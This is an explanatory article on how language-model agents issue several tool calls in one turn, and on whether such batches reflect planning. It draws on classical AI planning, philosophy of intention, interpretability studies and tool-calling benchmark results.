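# Parallel tool calls and planning in language-model agents

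## How a model issues several tool calls in one turn

A large language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. A language-model agent is a large language model connected to outside software, so that some of its text triggers actions such as a web search, a database query or a payment. To trigger an action, the model writes a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and its arguments. Software called the runtime reads the call, runs the tool and sends the result back to the model.

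Early research mostly studied whether a model could make a single tool call correctly. *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift since then toward coordinating many tools over long tasks, which includes working out which calls depend on others and which can run in parallel. Many models can now request several calls together, a practice their vendors call parallel tool calling or parallel function calling. A turn is everything a model generates between two outside inputs, such as a user message or a set of tool results. A batch is two or more calls issued in one turn, before the model has seen any of their results.

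It is hard to tell whether a model planned a batch of tool calls, even when the batch is sensible enough to look planned. The answer depends partly on how the model generates the text of the batch.

### From prompt to call

The developer supplies a name, a description and a list of arguments for each tool, and the provider's software turns these into text in the model's input. Anthropic's *Define tools* shows the template, which places formatting instructions, the tool definitions and the developer's own instructions, in that order, in the system prompt, the text that comes before the conversation. According to OpenAI's *Function calling*, OpenAI's tool definitions also go into the system message, in a syntax the model was trained on, and count as input tokens.

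Then the model starts to write. At each step it takes in the prompt and everything it has written so far, and gives every possible next token a probability. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SchemaFill*, write the simplest version, which always takes the most probable token, roughly as

$$y_i = \arg\max_v \; p(v \mid P, y_{<i})$$

where $P$ is the prompt and $y_{<i}$ is the output up to that point. A tool call comes out of this same loop. In a typical format the model writes a marker that opens the call, the tool's name, the arguments, and a marker that closes the call. What follows is either another opening marker or the end of the turn.

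Most of these tokens are easy to predict. *SimpleTool* (Shi, Wan and colleagues, 2026) sorts the tokens in a call into three kinds. Structural tokens, such as brackets and commas, are almost fully predictable from the format. Key tokens, such as argument names, are copied from the tool definitions. Value tokens, which give the choice of tool and the argument values, are the main source of uncertainty. The token between two calls doesn't fit this scheme very well, because it is punctuation in form but determines whether there will be another call.

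### The warmer city

Take the request "Check the weather in Paris and Tokyo, then book a flight to the warmer city." The agent has two tools, one that looks up the weather and one that books flights. The model's first turn might read as follows, with the markers in words, since each family of models has its own:

```
(call opens)
{"name": "get_weather", "arguments": {"city": "Paris"}}
(call closes)
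(call opens)
{"name": "get_weather", "arguments": {"city": "Tokyo"}}
(call closes)
(turn ends)
```

The runtime runs both lookups and returns, say, 9°C for Paris and 17°C for Tokyo. With those results now in its input, the model writes its second turn:

```
(call opens)
{"name": "book_flight", "arguments": {"destination": "Tokyo"}}
(call closes)
(turn ends)
```

Google's *Thought Signatures*, a page for developers who use its Gemini models, gives examples of both parallel and sequential calls. When a user asks for the weather in Paris and London, the model issues two calls in one response. When a user asks it to check a flight and book a taxi if the flight is delayed, the model first issues only the flight check, then issues the taxi call after the result shows a delay.

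The booking call needs the output of the two weather calls. This is a dependency, which means that one call needs another's output or a change the other makes. The format doesn't enforce dependencies. The user had asked for a flight and the booking tool was available, so the model could have included a booking call in the first turn with a guessed destination, and the runtime would have accepted it. The model could also have asked about Paris alone and left Tokyo for later. An explanation of the batch therefore has to cover why the model left out the booking call as well as why it made the two weather calls together.

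Models sometimes batch calls that depend on each other. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Parallel tool use* stated that Claude models issue dependent calls in separate turns, but added that they might occasionally batch them, for example when creating a resource and updating it. The current version no longer includes the general assurance. It advises developers on what to do when a batch seems to contain dependent calls, and still suggests an extra instruction: "Only batch tool calls that are independent of each other."

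### Written in sequence, run in parallel

The calls in a turn can run in parallel, but the model writes them one after another. *W&D* (Lin, Liew and colleagues, 2026) represents a turn as one stretch of reasoning $R_t$ followed by a set of calls $\{A_t^{(1)}, \dots, A_t^{(m)}\}$, for which the environment returns a matching set of results. Chen and colleagues represent the model's output as an ordered sequence $((t_1, a_1), \dots, (t_K, a_K))$, where each pair is a tool and its arguments. These representations are compatible because the runtime receives a collection of calls that it can run at the same time, while the model produces a string in which Paris comes before Tokyo. When the model writes "Tokyo", its input already includes the Paris call but not the temperature in Paris, because the runtime sends out the calls only once the whole sequence is complete.

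While looking for ways to make tool calling faster, Chen and colleagues roughly measured how much later calls depend on the text of earlier ones. They took a model's ordinary output on BFCL, a standard benchmark for tool calling, kept the calls and argument names, and blanked out every value. The model then filled in each blank separately, seeing the full layout but none of the other values. Among 270 responses with at least three calls, 6.7% had departed from the ordinary output by the end of the first call and 43.3% by the end of the third.

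These are running totals, so some rise was inevitable. But if every call had departed as often as the first, the total after three calls would have been at most 20.1%, so later calls must have departed more often. The most likely reason is that they were missing text the model would normally have had in its context, though later calls may also be harder to fill in. A departure isn't necessarily a mistake, since a search query worded slightly differently may work equally well.

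If the model can fit each call to the ones it has already written, it can produce a coherent batch without having planned any of it before the first token.

Models usually write tool calls in sequence, but they don't have to. Shi and colleagues retrained Qwen models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters to produce the tool's name and each argument in separate streams at the same time, so the wait depends on the longest stream rather than the total length. Accuracy rose by 2.9% on average, and they attribute the method's success to weak dependence among arguments. This seems to conflict a little with Chen and colleagues' 43.3%, but the two teams measured different things. Shi and colleagues trained models for the new format and scored whether the calls were correct, while Chen and colleagues checked whether a model could reproduce its usual output without the usual context.

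### What the model settles and what the runtime settles

The model's output determines which tools to use, how many calls to make, in what order, with what contents, and when to stop. We can call these the model's choices in the sense that they depend on what it writes, but this doesn't imply that the model deliberated.

The runtime and the developer who configures it determine how the calls are executed. Anthropic doesn't prescribe an order for ordinary tools, so developers can run a batch of calls all at once, one after another, or in some mixture. It suggests running calls together when they only read information and don't affect one another, and considering a fixed order when they have side effects. According to Google's *Function calling with the Gemini API*, each call has an identifier, so results can come back in any order and still be matched to the right call.

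Anthropic's tools for operating a computer or a web browser are an exception. When Claude issues several of these actions in one turn, the runtime must carry them out in the order written and stop at the first failure. A later call can therefore safely rely on a change made by an earlier one, such as a click that opens the text box the next action fills. Whether a dependency within a batch is an error thus depends on the rules for executing it. Even with ordered execution, the model cannot batch a call if it must read an earlier call's output to write the arguments, as in the flight example.

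Developers can also forbid batches. OpenAI's `parallel_tool_calls` setting limits the model to at most one call per turn when it is false. Anthropic's equivalent is `disable_parallel_tool_use`. OpenAI also lets developers force a call to one particular function, and it keeps its own built-in tools out of batches. With batching off, the request about Paris and Tokyo takes three turns of calls instead of two. A run of single calls in an agent's logs may result from these settings rather than the model's choice, so anyone interpreting the logs needs to know the settings first.

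### The feature since 2023

OpenAI introduced the feature at its DevDay conference in November 2023 (InfoQ, 2023). Its announcement gave the example of a driver asking to open the car window and turn off the air conditioning. This had previously taken several round trips between the application and the model, but the new GPT-4 Turbo and an updated GPT-3.5 Turbo could handle it in one message.

Parallel tool calls were introduced for efficiency, and the savings can be large. In tests by Lin and colleagues, a web-research agent making one call per turn reached 66% accuracy, at a cost of $102.50 per 100 tasks and an average of about 1,520 seconds per task. With three calls per turn, it reached 68% accuracy, at $65.70 per 100 tasks and about 900 seconds per task.

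Models did not always make parallel calls when they could. Anthropic's *Encouraging parallel tool calls with a batch tool* (2025) offered developers a workaround, an extra tool that only wraps several calls to other tools. In *Parallel Tool-use Documentation for API models?*, a user on OpenAI's developer forum described a similar wrapper named `multi_tool_use` inside OpenAI's own format, though this is one user's account and not the company's. With a wrapper, the model picks the batching tool before it names any of the tools inside, whereas in the plain format a batch and a single call can be identical up to the end of the first call.

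By late 2026, models routinely batch tool calls. Anthropic says that Claude 4 and later models do so by default when a request benefits from several tools. In a guide whose examples use GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI advises developers to assume that a response may contain several calls. Google distinguishes parallel calling, for functions that don't depend on each other, from compositional calling, where one function needs the result of another. Google's example of compositional calling is setting a thermostat according to the temperature in London. The Paris and Tokyo request needs both parallel and compositional calling.

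### Reasoning before the calls

Some models write out their reasoning before calling a tool, while others call it immediately. Often the same model can do either. According to Anthropic, when a developer forces its model to use a tool, the model skips its thinking and the response opens with the call. In an example from Anthropic's older documentation, the model lists its steps, a weather lookup and then a time lookup, before writing the first call.

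In that older example, the model writes out a plan before it acts, and anyone can compare the plan with the calls that follow. Without such text, any plan must be latent, meaning that it exists only in the model's internal computation. The two cases can be hard to tell apart in commercial products, because the provider may hide the reasoning. Google returns it only as an encrypted "thought signature", which developers must send back with the tool results. In a batch, only the first call carries a signature, whereas calls in successive turns each carry a new one. For the flight request, the Paris call would carry a signature, the Tokyo call would not, and the booking call would carry a new one. This pattern is consistent with one stretch of reasoning covering the whole batch, but it is a rule about message formats and would look the same if the reasoning had never covered Tokyo.

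### Looking inside the model

Researchers have to examine the model's computation directly to look for latent planning. A forward pass is one run of the network, from the text so far to the probabilities for the next token. The network is a stack of layers, each of which transforms the numbers it receives from the layer below. A hidden state is the vector of numbers at one token position and one layer. Later positions can draw on hidden states from earlier ones, so something the model computed while reading the request can stay available throughout the batch.

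A probe is a small predictor that researchers train to read a property from hidden states. They could train one to predict, from the hidden state just before the Paris call, whether a second call will follow. If the probe succeeds, the hidden state contains that information, but the model may not be using it. Researchers have to intervene to test whether it is. In activation patching, they replace a hidden state with one from another run, such as one where the user asked only about Paris, and check whether the Tokyo call disappears. In steering, they add a chosen direction to a hidden state, such as one associated with issuing more calls, and check whether the output changes accordingly.

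Before the model writes the first token of the Paris call, it may already represent the later Tokyo call and the booking it will hold back, and that representation may shape what it writes. Alternatively, familiar cues in the request may trigger a learned pattern, or the model may finish each call and only then compute whether to add another.

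## What would count as planning

The word "plan" can refer to a thing, such as an itinerary, or to the activity of working one out. An itinerary is still a plan if the traveller copied it from a guidebook without thinking about it. The same can be true of tool calls. Suppose a short program reads a user's message from left to right, requests a weather lookup for every city name it finds, and does nothing else. Given the request to check Paris and Tokyo and book a flight to the warmer city, it would issue exactly the two calls in the model's first turn. Those calls are a sensible first step toward the flight, but the program contains nothing about flights, and it writes the Paris call before it reaches the word "Tokyo". Only a different message would reveal how the program works. Given "My sister lives in Tokyo. What's the weather in Paris?", it would look up both cities, although the user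 asked only about Paris.

A sensible batch of tool calls is therefore evidence that the output is a plan, or part of one, but not that the model did any planning. AI researchers have long had exact ways to check whether a list of actions is a plan. They agree much less about how to tell whether a language model planned, and the same model can count as planning under one definition but not under another.

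### Plans in classical AI

The standard formal account goes back to STRIPS, a program that Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson developed at SRI International in 1971. A state of the world is a set of facts. An action has preconditions, which are facts that must hold before anyone can carry it out, and effects, which are facts it adds and facts it deletes. Carrying out action $a$ in state $s$ gives a new state:

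$$s' = (s \setminus \mathrm{Del}(a)) \cup \mathrm{Add}(a)$$

A planning problem consists of a starting state, a goal and a set of available actions. A sequence of actions is a valid plan if every action's preconditions hold when it is executed and the goal holds at the end. Whether a plan is valid doesn't depend on how the sequence was produced.

In this tradition, planning is the search for a valid sequence of actions. A planner can search forward from the starting state, trying actions whose preconditions hold and computing the state each would produce. It can also search backward, picking an action that would achieve the goal and treating its preconditions as new goals. With $b$ options at each of $n$ steps, a brute-force search may have to examine on the order of $b^n$ sequences. Searching backward often takes less computation, because many actions may be possible at the start but few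 are relevant to the goal.

The flight request fits this format if we treat knowing a temperature as a fact that a lookup can add:

```
get_weather(Paris)    needs: nothing
                      adds:  Paris temperature known
get_weather(Tokyo)    needs: nothing
                      adds:  Tokyo temperature known
book_flight(warmer)   needs: both temperatures known
                      adds:  flight booked
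```

A backward search would start from "flight booked", find that only the booking call adds it, set the two temperatures as new goals, and find a lookup for each. Classical planning doesn't fit this example perfectly, because classical planners usually assume complete knowledge of the starting state, and an agent that knew both temperatures wouldn't need to look them up. The plan here also has to leave the destination open until the results arrive.

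### Several actions in one step

The request leaves open whether to look up Paris or Tokyo first. A planner that outputs a single sequence has to pick an order anyway, whereas a partial-order planner fixes an order only where something requires it. *Basic POCL Planning Algorithm*, a short account of one family of these planners, represents a plan as four sets $\langle \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{L}, \mathcal{O}, \mathcal{B} \rangle$. In the flight example, the actions $\mathcal{A}$ are the two lookups and the booking. The causal links $\mathcal{L}$ record that each lookup supplies a temperature to the booking. The ordering constraints $\mathcal{O}$ put both lookups before the booking but leave the lookups unordered, and the bindings $\mathcal{B}$ restrict the destination to the warmer city. Drawing the calls as points and the dependencies as arrows gives a dependency graph, here with an arrow from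 each lookup to the booking.

An even closer match to a batch comes from Blum and Furst (1997), in *Fast Planning Through Planning Graph Analysis*, who introduced a planner called Graphplan. Its plans assign actions to numbered time steps, and one step can hold several actions as long as no two of them interfere. Actions $a$ and $b$ interfere if

$$\mathrm{Del}(a) \cap \big(\mathrm{Pre}(b) \cup \mathrm{Add}(b)\big) \neq \varnothing$$

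or if the same holds with $a$ and $b$ swapped. In other words, one of them deletes something that the other needs or produces. In their main example, rockets have to carry cargo between cities. Graphplan loads all the cargo in step 1, moves the rockets in step 2 and unloads everything in step 3. The loading actions can happen in any order with the same outcome. Loading a rocket in London and flying that rocket to Paris cannot share a step, because the flight deletes the fact that the rocket is in London.

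At each step, Graphplan lists the actions that might be possible and the facts they might make true, marking pairs that cannot go together. Once all the goals appear without a known conflict, it searches backward for a set of compatible actions that achieves them, then for a set that achieves those actions' preconditions, and so on back to the start. If the search fails, it adds another step and tries again. Blum and Furst prove that the list grows only polynomially with the size of the problem and the number of steps, and that if a valid plan exists, Graphplan returns one with the fewest possible time steps. For the flight request, the two lookups would go in step 1 and the booking in step 2.

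The model's two turns have exactly this form. A batch matches a Graphplan step if every call's preconditions already hold when the turn begins and no two calls interfere. A batch can fail in either respect. Adding the booking to the first turn would violate the rule about preconditions, since neither temperature is known yet. Reading a file and deleting it in the same batch would violate the rule about interference. (A batch of Anthropic's computer-use actions, which run in order, is instead a short ordered plan squeezed into one turn.)

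However, only the form of the output matches. Graphplan works backward from the goal to find its two steps, and it finishes the whole plan before anyone carries out the first action. A language-model agent writes one batch of calls and waits for the results. Its first turn would look the same if the model had computed nothing about the booking, and the city-spotting code would also pass Blum and Furst's test.

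### Plans as commitments

The philosopher Michael Bratman instead asks how having a plan affects an agent's later thinking. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) distinguishes the recipes an agent merely knows about from the plans the agent has adopted. Someone may know three routes to the airport and intend to take none of them. Adopting a plan commits her to it, and that commitment affects how she reasons. If she plans to attend a meeting, for example, she has to work out how to get there on time and rule out options that clash with it, and she can plan the rest of her day on the assumption that she will be there. Bratman, Israel and Pollack argue that agents need such commitments because deliberation takes time and the world can change while it goes on.

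Adopted plans have to be fairly stable, or they would save no deliberation. They also have to be partial, since nobody can foresee every detail. Bratman and colleagues give the example of a person who decides to buy a book but leaves open whether to pay with Visa or MasterCard. The flight request lends itself to a partial plan in which the agent decides to book a flight but leaves the destination open until the temperatures come back. Bratman's *Rational Planning Agency* presents the same idea, describing plans as settling questions about the future, which raises problems about how to carry them out and filters the possible solutions.

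If a model had a plan like this, it would have a reason to leave the booking out of the first turn while still working toward it. But it is hard to observe within a batch whether the plan is stable, because no outside input arrives between the Paris call and the Tokyo call that could disrupt it. Researchers would have to introduce a disruption themselves, for instance by altering what the model has written partway through the turn.

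Researchers can measure a more limited kind of commitment in models that reason in text before acting. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) checks, at many points in the reasoning, which action the model would most probably give if forced to answer there. It defines "action commitment" as the earliest point after which that action no longer changes. The median commitment point was 49% of the way through the reasoning, and the preferred action switched an average of 6.0 times before then. A preference that stops changing is part of what Bratman describes, but this measure doesn't show that the settled preference affects the model's reasoning, for example by screening out alternatives.

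Some philosophers would object to using Bratman's terms for language models. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) notes that accounts like his use bounded rationality, the need to get by with limited time and computing power, to distinguish intentions from mere objectives. It argues that reinforcement learning makes chatbots approximate optimisers of a reward, which may give them objectives but no intentions. If that is right, no current chatbot plans in Bratman's full sense, regardless of what its hidden states contain.

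Philosophers dispute Bratman's theory as an account of people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) records doubts about whether intentions have any special consistency requirements and whether every intentional action involves a plan. For tool calls, it is enough to use a more modest part of the theory, that something the agent settled earlier constrains what it does later. Researchers can look for that constraint in a network without first deciding whether the network has intentions.

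### Three definitions for language models

The weakest of three recent definitions comes from Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*. They train a probe $h_\theta$ on the model's hidden states $H_x^l$ at layer $l$ after it has read the prompt $x$ and before it has written anything. The probe tries to predict some attribute $g$ of the coming response $y$:

$$h_\theta(H_x^l) \rightarrow g(y)$$

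The attribute $g(y)$ might be the length of the response or the animal that will appear in a story. For an agent, it could be the number of calls in the batch. If the predictions are clearly better than a trivial baseline, Dong and colleagues conclude that the model exhibits "response planning", but they leave open whether the information they read out influences what the model writes.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, object that this is too easy to satisfy. Their example is a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict numbers far ahead, because each number determines all the later ones, but the task requires no planning. The model needs only the previous number to produce the next, so it can write 2 without having computed anything about 6.

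Dong and colleagues' rules would exclude the simplest version of this example. They only study attributes that the first token of the response doesn't already determine, and a probe couldn't beat a constant guess on an attribute that never varied. But the objection still applies to a slightly different program, one that opens every form letter with the same paragraph and copies the customer's order number from the prompt when it reaches the last line. The order number varies and the first word of the letter doesn't reveal it, yet a probe on the program's input could predict it perfectly. Likewise, a probe that predicts a Tokyo lookup may only be detecting that the user mentioned Tokyo.

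Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, therefore require an effect on the output. They break the model's internal activity into features, each of which ideally stands for one concept. A feature encodes a future token $y_m$ if that token is among those the feature most strongly promotes. To test whether the feature matters, they suppress it at an early position and let the model write the text again. They count the feature as planning only if three things happen:

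1. the next token $y_n$ changes;
2. at least one token between $y_n$ and $y_m$ changes;
3. $y_m$ no longer appears.

Nainani and colleagues call it improvisation if a feature points to a future token but only affects the output immediately before that token. A model that wrote numbers by adding two each time would count as improvising at best, because suppressing an early trace of 6 wouldn't change the 2. The researchers also have a "can't say" category for ambiguous cases, and they don't present their definition as complete.

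Hanna and Ameisen set two conditions for planning. A representation must cause the model to produce a specific token or concept more than one position later, which they call forward planning. It must also cause the model to write a context that prepares for that token or concept, which they call backward planning. When a model completes "Someone who handles financial records is", a representation of "accountant" meets both conditions if it leads the model to write "an" rather than "a" and then "accountant". An earlier version of the work, *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?*, called this definition "stringent".

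Their contrasting example is "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may well represent Austin as soon as it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". But the model would write "is" whatever the capital was. The backward condition fails because the representation causes the later word without shaping the words before it.

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026), a study of rhyming couplets, draws a distinction that falls between prediction and these two-part tests. A hidden state is a "planning-compatible representation" if a probe can read the coming rhyme from it substantially better than from other positions. It is a "causally active planning site" only if replacing it with a hidden state from a run with a different rhyme redirects the output toward that rhyme. Ma and Rui found that, at the end of a couplet's first line, many models have a planning-compatible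 representation but no causally active planning site. Even the causal test requires only a forward effect on the rhyme, and the words leading up to it need not change.

The table applies the three definitions to two cases. In the first, later output is predictable, but nothing computed earlier affects it. In the second, a representation present before the Paris call causes the later Tokyo call but doesn't affect how the model writes the Paris call.

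| Definition | Requirement | Predictable output with no early cause | Early cause of the Tokyo call that leaves the Paris call unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | A probe predicts an attribute of the response from the prompt's hidden states | Planning, if the first token doesn't already determine the attribute | Planning, if a probe can read it |
| Nainani and colleagues | A feature encodes a future token, and suppressing it changes the next token, changes a token in between and removes the future token | Not planning | Not planning, and "can't say" if the prompt contains "Tokyo" |
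| Hanna and Ameisen | A representation causes a later token or concept and also causes the context that prepares for it | Not planning | Forward planning only, so not latent planning |

### Why tool calls are an awkward case

The last column shows a difficulty in applying these definitions to agents. They were designed for ordinary text, where a later word often constrains the words before it. But calls in a good batch are independent, so the model doesn't need to prepare for the Tokyo call when it writes the Paris call. It could choose both lookups before writing any tokens and still not meet the two stricter definitions.

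Choosing which actions share a step is a central part of classical planning, so the lack of reasoning back from Tokyo to Paris may not be enough to support that verdict. Both lookups are there because the booking needs them, and neither is there for the other, which suggests looking for backward planning from the booking instead. The original request is a poor test because the user explicitly asks for the weather. Suppose the user writes only "Book me a flight to whichever of Paris and Tokyo is warmer." Now the lookups appear in the batch because of a later call that the model hasn't written yet. If a representation of the booking causes the lookups, this comes close to Hanna and Ameisen's second condition, although the booking falls in a later turn and depends on results from outside the model.

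The format of the calls can also create an early choice that depends on what comes later, like the choice between "a" and "an". With a wrapper tool, the model must commit to several calls before it writes the first. A representation of the later calls would satisfy both conditions if it caused the model to choose the wrapper and then to write those calls. The plain format has no such opening choice, so the evidence might come from a sentence before the calls that mentions both cities, or from how two search queries divide a topic.

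A more mundane problem is that the prompt already contains most of a tool call, including the names of the cities. Nainani and colleagues classify such cases as "can't say", because a feature for "Tokyo" may reflect attention to the user's words rather than a plan to write the word later. Asking about "the capitals of France and Japan" would keep the city names out of the prompt, but the tool's name would still be there.

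### Three explanations of the same batch

With these definitions in hand, it is easier to say how the rival explanations of the Paris and Tokyo batch differ.

According to the template account, cues in the request trigger a pattern of calls that the model learned in training. The pattern here might be "one lookup per named item, and nothing with consequences until the results are in". The cues could be the two city names, the word "and" and the presence of a weather tool. This explains why the booking is missing without assuming that the model represents it at all. It also implies that the model will make mistakes when the usual cues accompany an unusual dependency. For example, the request "Check the weather in Paris and, only if it's raining there, in Tokyo" comes with the same cues, but the Tokyo lookup has to wait for the Paris result. A model relying on those cues alone would batch both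 lookups.

Researchers need to say which cues the template account includes before they run the test. Otherwise, a defender could add cues after seeing each result, and no result would count against the account. For example, a defender could reply that "only if" is a cue too and that the model has learned a finer template, which may be true.

On the one-at-a-time account, the important computation happens at the boundary between calls. After closing the Paris call, the model compares the request with what it has written so far, and the missing Tokyo lookup makes another call likely. After the Tokyo call, the only task left is a booking that needs temperatures the model doesn't have yet, so it ends its turn. If this account is right, changing the hidden state at the boundary should be enough to remove the Tokyo call, while changing it just before the Paris call should have little effect on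 whether a second call follows, provided the model can still read the original request.

On the advance-plan account, by contrast, that early hidden state already represents the Tokyo call before the Paris call opens, and this representation helps produce the Tokyo call. If researchers replace it with a representation of a London lookup, the second call should change or disappear, even though "Tokyo" is still in the request. The model may also already represent the booking as something to leave for a later turn. In a format with a wrapper, the plan should also affect which wrapper the model chooses.

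A probe alone can't distinguish between these accounts, because the request is in the model's input from the beginning and the hidden states before the first call could carry information about Tokyo under all three. Interventions are more informative but can also mislead. If replacing the early hidden state has no effect, the model may still have had a plan and recovered the missing part from the request at the boundary. If the replacement removes the Tokyo call, it may have done so by changing the model's representation of the request, for example to one in which the user asked about only one city. A convincing experiment would need to change the planned calls while leaving that representation intact.

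The accounts can also overlap. If a template unfolds call by call, it gives the same predictions as the one-at-a-time account for this request. If the cues instead set up a representation of the entire batch before the first token, the template account explains where the plan came from and the advance-plan account describes how it works. A single model may also work differently on different requests. Nainani and colleagues found a model that planned some pieces of code and improvised others.

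### Does pattern matching rule out planning?

People often deny that a model plans because "it's only pattern matching", and there is a good argument for this. Searching for a plan involves considering alternatives and rejecting those that don't lead to the goal, which recalling a memorised response does not. Suppose someone ran Graphplan on every rocket problem up to a certain size and stored the answers in a table. A program that looked up answers in the table would output excellent plans, but Graphplan would have done the planning earlier. A language model could be in a similar position. The people who wrote its training examples may have worked out that lookups come before bookings, or trial and error during training may have favoured that order. When the model repeats the pattern, it uses the result of that work without redoing it.

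AI researchers have never reserved the word "planning" for search from scratch. Case-based planners keep a library of old plans, retrieve one that suits the new problem and adapt it. Their designers were partly thinking of routines like the daily commute, which people repeat in roughly the same way with little thought. Bratman and colleagues mention work from the 1980s that compiled an agent's knowledge in advance so that it could act without explicit reasoning. If the compiled agent always does what a reasoning agent would have done, it seems arbitrary to say that only the reasoning agent can act on a plan.

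Learning can also produce more than a table of answers, as two examples from games described by Nainani and colleagues show. Erik Jenner and colleagues found that the network of Leela Chess Zero, a chess program, represents good moves up to three half-moves ahead. Thomas Bush and colleagues found that an agent trained on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, encodes the sequence of pushes it needs. Training shaped both networks, so in one sense everything they do is a learned pattern, but they learned to represent actions several steps ahead.

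Hanna and Ameisen's view of language models makes a sharp line even harder to draw. They don't think the models they studied have one general planning mechanism. They expect a model to learn planning task by task, sooner for tasks that are common and matter more for reducing its training loss. A model might then plan the choice between "a" and "an" but not the end of a couplet. Each such ability would be a learned association, and some would still meet the strict definition.

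So we can conclude little about planning during generation from how a behaviour arose in training. It is more useful to ask whether a shortcut goes straight from cues to the next token or passes through a representation of later calls. A program that uses the table of rocket plans could do either. It might copy out one action at a time, tracking only its place in the table, or it might load the complete plan into memory and adjust the early actions to suit the later ones. The second program uses a plan even though it does no search.

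The two kinds of shortcut should also respond differently to new conditions. Suppose the weather tool's description changes to say that one call accepts a list of cities, or that each call cancels any lookup still in progress. Making the usual two calls together would be wasteful in the first case and, by Blum and Furst's rule, invalid in the second. A model that goes straight from two city names to two lookups would still make both calls together. A model that represents both lookups and how they affect each other has the information it needs to write a single call with a list in the first case, or to leave Tokyo for the next turn in the second.

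## What the calls themselves can show

Anyone with an agent's logs can study its tool calls without access to its hidden states, and benchmarks have produced a lot of evidence about these calls. Most of it comes from requests where every call could be sent at once. A model can do very well on such requests without working out that one call has to wait for another.

### Independent calls in BFCL

Chen and colleagues took the requests for their fill-in-the-blanks experiment from *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025). BFCL scores a model by parsing its calls into function names and arguments and comparing these with a reference answer.

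In the single-turn categories, "simple" requests offer one tool and need one call. "Multiple" requests offer several tools but, despite the name, still need only one call. Only the "parallel" and "parallel-multiple" categories need a batch of calls. In the parallel category, the model calls one tool repeatedly. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) gives the example of a weather lookup for several cities. In parallel-multiple, the model also has to choose among tools. Each category has a "live" counterpart with requests from real users.

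Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026), in *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling*, write the solution to a request as a dependency graph $G_x = (C_x, E_x)$, where $C_x$ is the set of calls and $E_x$ the set of dependencies. In both parallel categories,

$$|C_x| > 1 \quad \text{and} \quad E_x = \varnothing$$

So the model must get the number of calls and their arguments right, but it never has to hold a call back. Making one call for each thing the user named is enough for many of these requests, and the city-spotting program would get full marks on the weather example.

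*Small Reasoning Models are Instruction Followers in Function Calling* (Taheri, Naaman and colleagues, 2026) lists scores on version 3 of the benchmark for several commercial models, most from 2025. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in the four categories without live requests.

| Model | Simple | Multiple | Parallel | Parallel-multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72.6 | 95.5 | 94.5 | 92.0 |
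| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.8 | 95.5 | 93.5 | 88.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.9 | 88.0 | 89.0 | 77.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.4 | 86.0 | 69.0 | 40.0 |
| o4-mini | 70.6 | 84.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Both Claude models and GPT-5.2 did better on parallel requests than on simple ones, so many of their errors had nothing to do with batching. The live parallel scores are too noisy to add much evidence. EvalScope's *bfcl v4*, a guide to running the benchmark's current version, lists only 16 live parallel requests, so a single request changes the score by more than six percentage points.

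*The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models released between November 2024 and July 2026 on 309 requests from version 4. In the ordinary tool-calling format, the models averaged 86.1% on simple requests, 85.5% on the two parallel categories and 66.1% on live parallel requests. Overall, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 84.5%, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 72.2%, and GPT-4o, the oldest of the 14, scored 81.9%. GPT-4o beat GPT-5.6 Sol by almost ten points, so the test probably measures planning ability only partly, if at all. The scorer fails an answer if any argument differs from the reference in more than punctuation or capitalization, which may explain much of the gap.

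Patel and colleagues also tried much longer batches. In one example, the model had to look up the populations of seven invented countries, and other requests needed up to 48 calls. Ten of the 14 models made every call in all 32 tests.

The one-at-a-time account easily explains a batch of 48 correct calls, because the request already contains the list and the model only has to find its place after each call and copy the next name. The advance-plan account also fits the result. When Patel and colleagues tested larger batches, Claude Sonnet 5 was still perfect at 70 calls, fell to 75% at 72 and failed completely at 100, while GPT-5.6 Sol was perfect at 100. They suspect that the limit comes from how Anthropic's models write out blocks of parallel calls.

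### Dependent calls in NESTFUL

*NESTFUL* (Basu, Abdelaziz and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of more than 1,800 requests in which at least one call uses another's output. Most are mathematical word problems, which need 5.1 calls on average. The rest involve general programming functions and need about two.

In one example, a model has to find the difference between the squares of 4 and 3, which takes two calls to a squaring tool and one to a subtraction tool. The model writes all three calls in a single response and labels each one. The subtraction needs numbers the model doesn't have yet, so the model writes references such as `$var_1.result$`, which software replaces with the values once the squaring calls have run.

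NESTFUL therefore tests whether a model can declare a dependency, but never requires it to end its turn and wait for a result. The usual tool-calling format has no placeholder for an earlier call's output, so a model that recognises a dependency has to do exactly that.

The benchmark's strictest score, full match, requires the calls and arguments to match the reference sequence exactly. Its win rate only requires that the calls run and produce the right final answer. In 2024, with three worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o had a full match on 28% of requests and a win rate of 60%. *Harness Engineering in LLM Tool Use via Agent-Native Reusable Tool Primitives* (2026) reports newer results under the same conditions: 42% full match and a 68% win rate for GPT-5.4, 41% and 67% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 40% and 65% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 results are well below what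 GPT-5.2 and the two Claude models scored in BFCL's parallel category, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's win rate is close to the 69% that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored there.

Popescu and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B, a small open model with 8 billion parameters, on both benchmarks. It got 91.5% of BFCL's parallel requests right but had a win rate of only 34.5% on NESTFUL. It hardly ever chose the wrong tools on NESTFUL, where its score for tool names was 0.979 out of 1.

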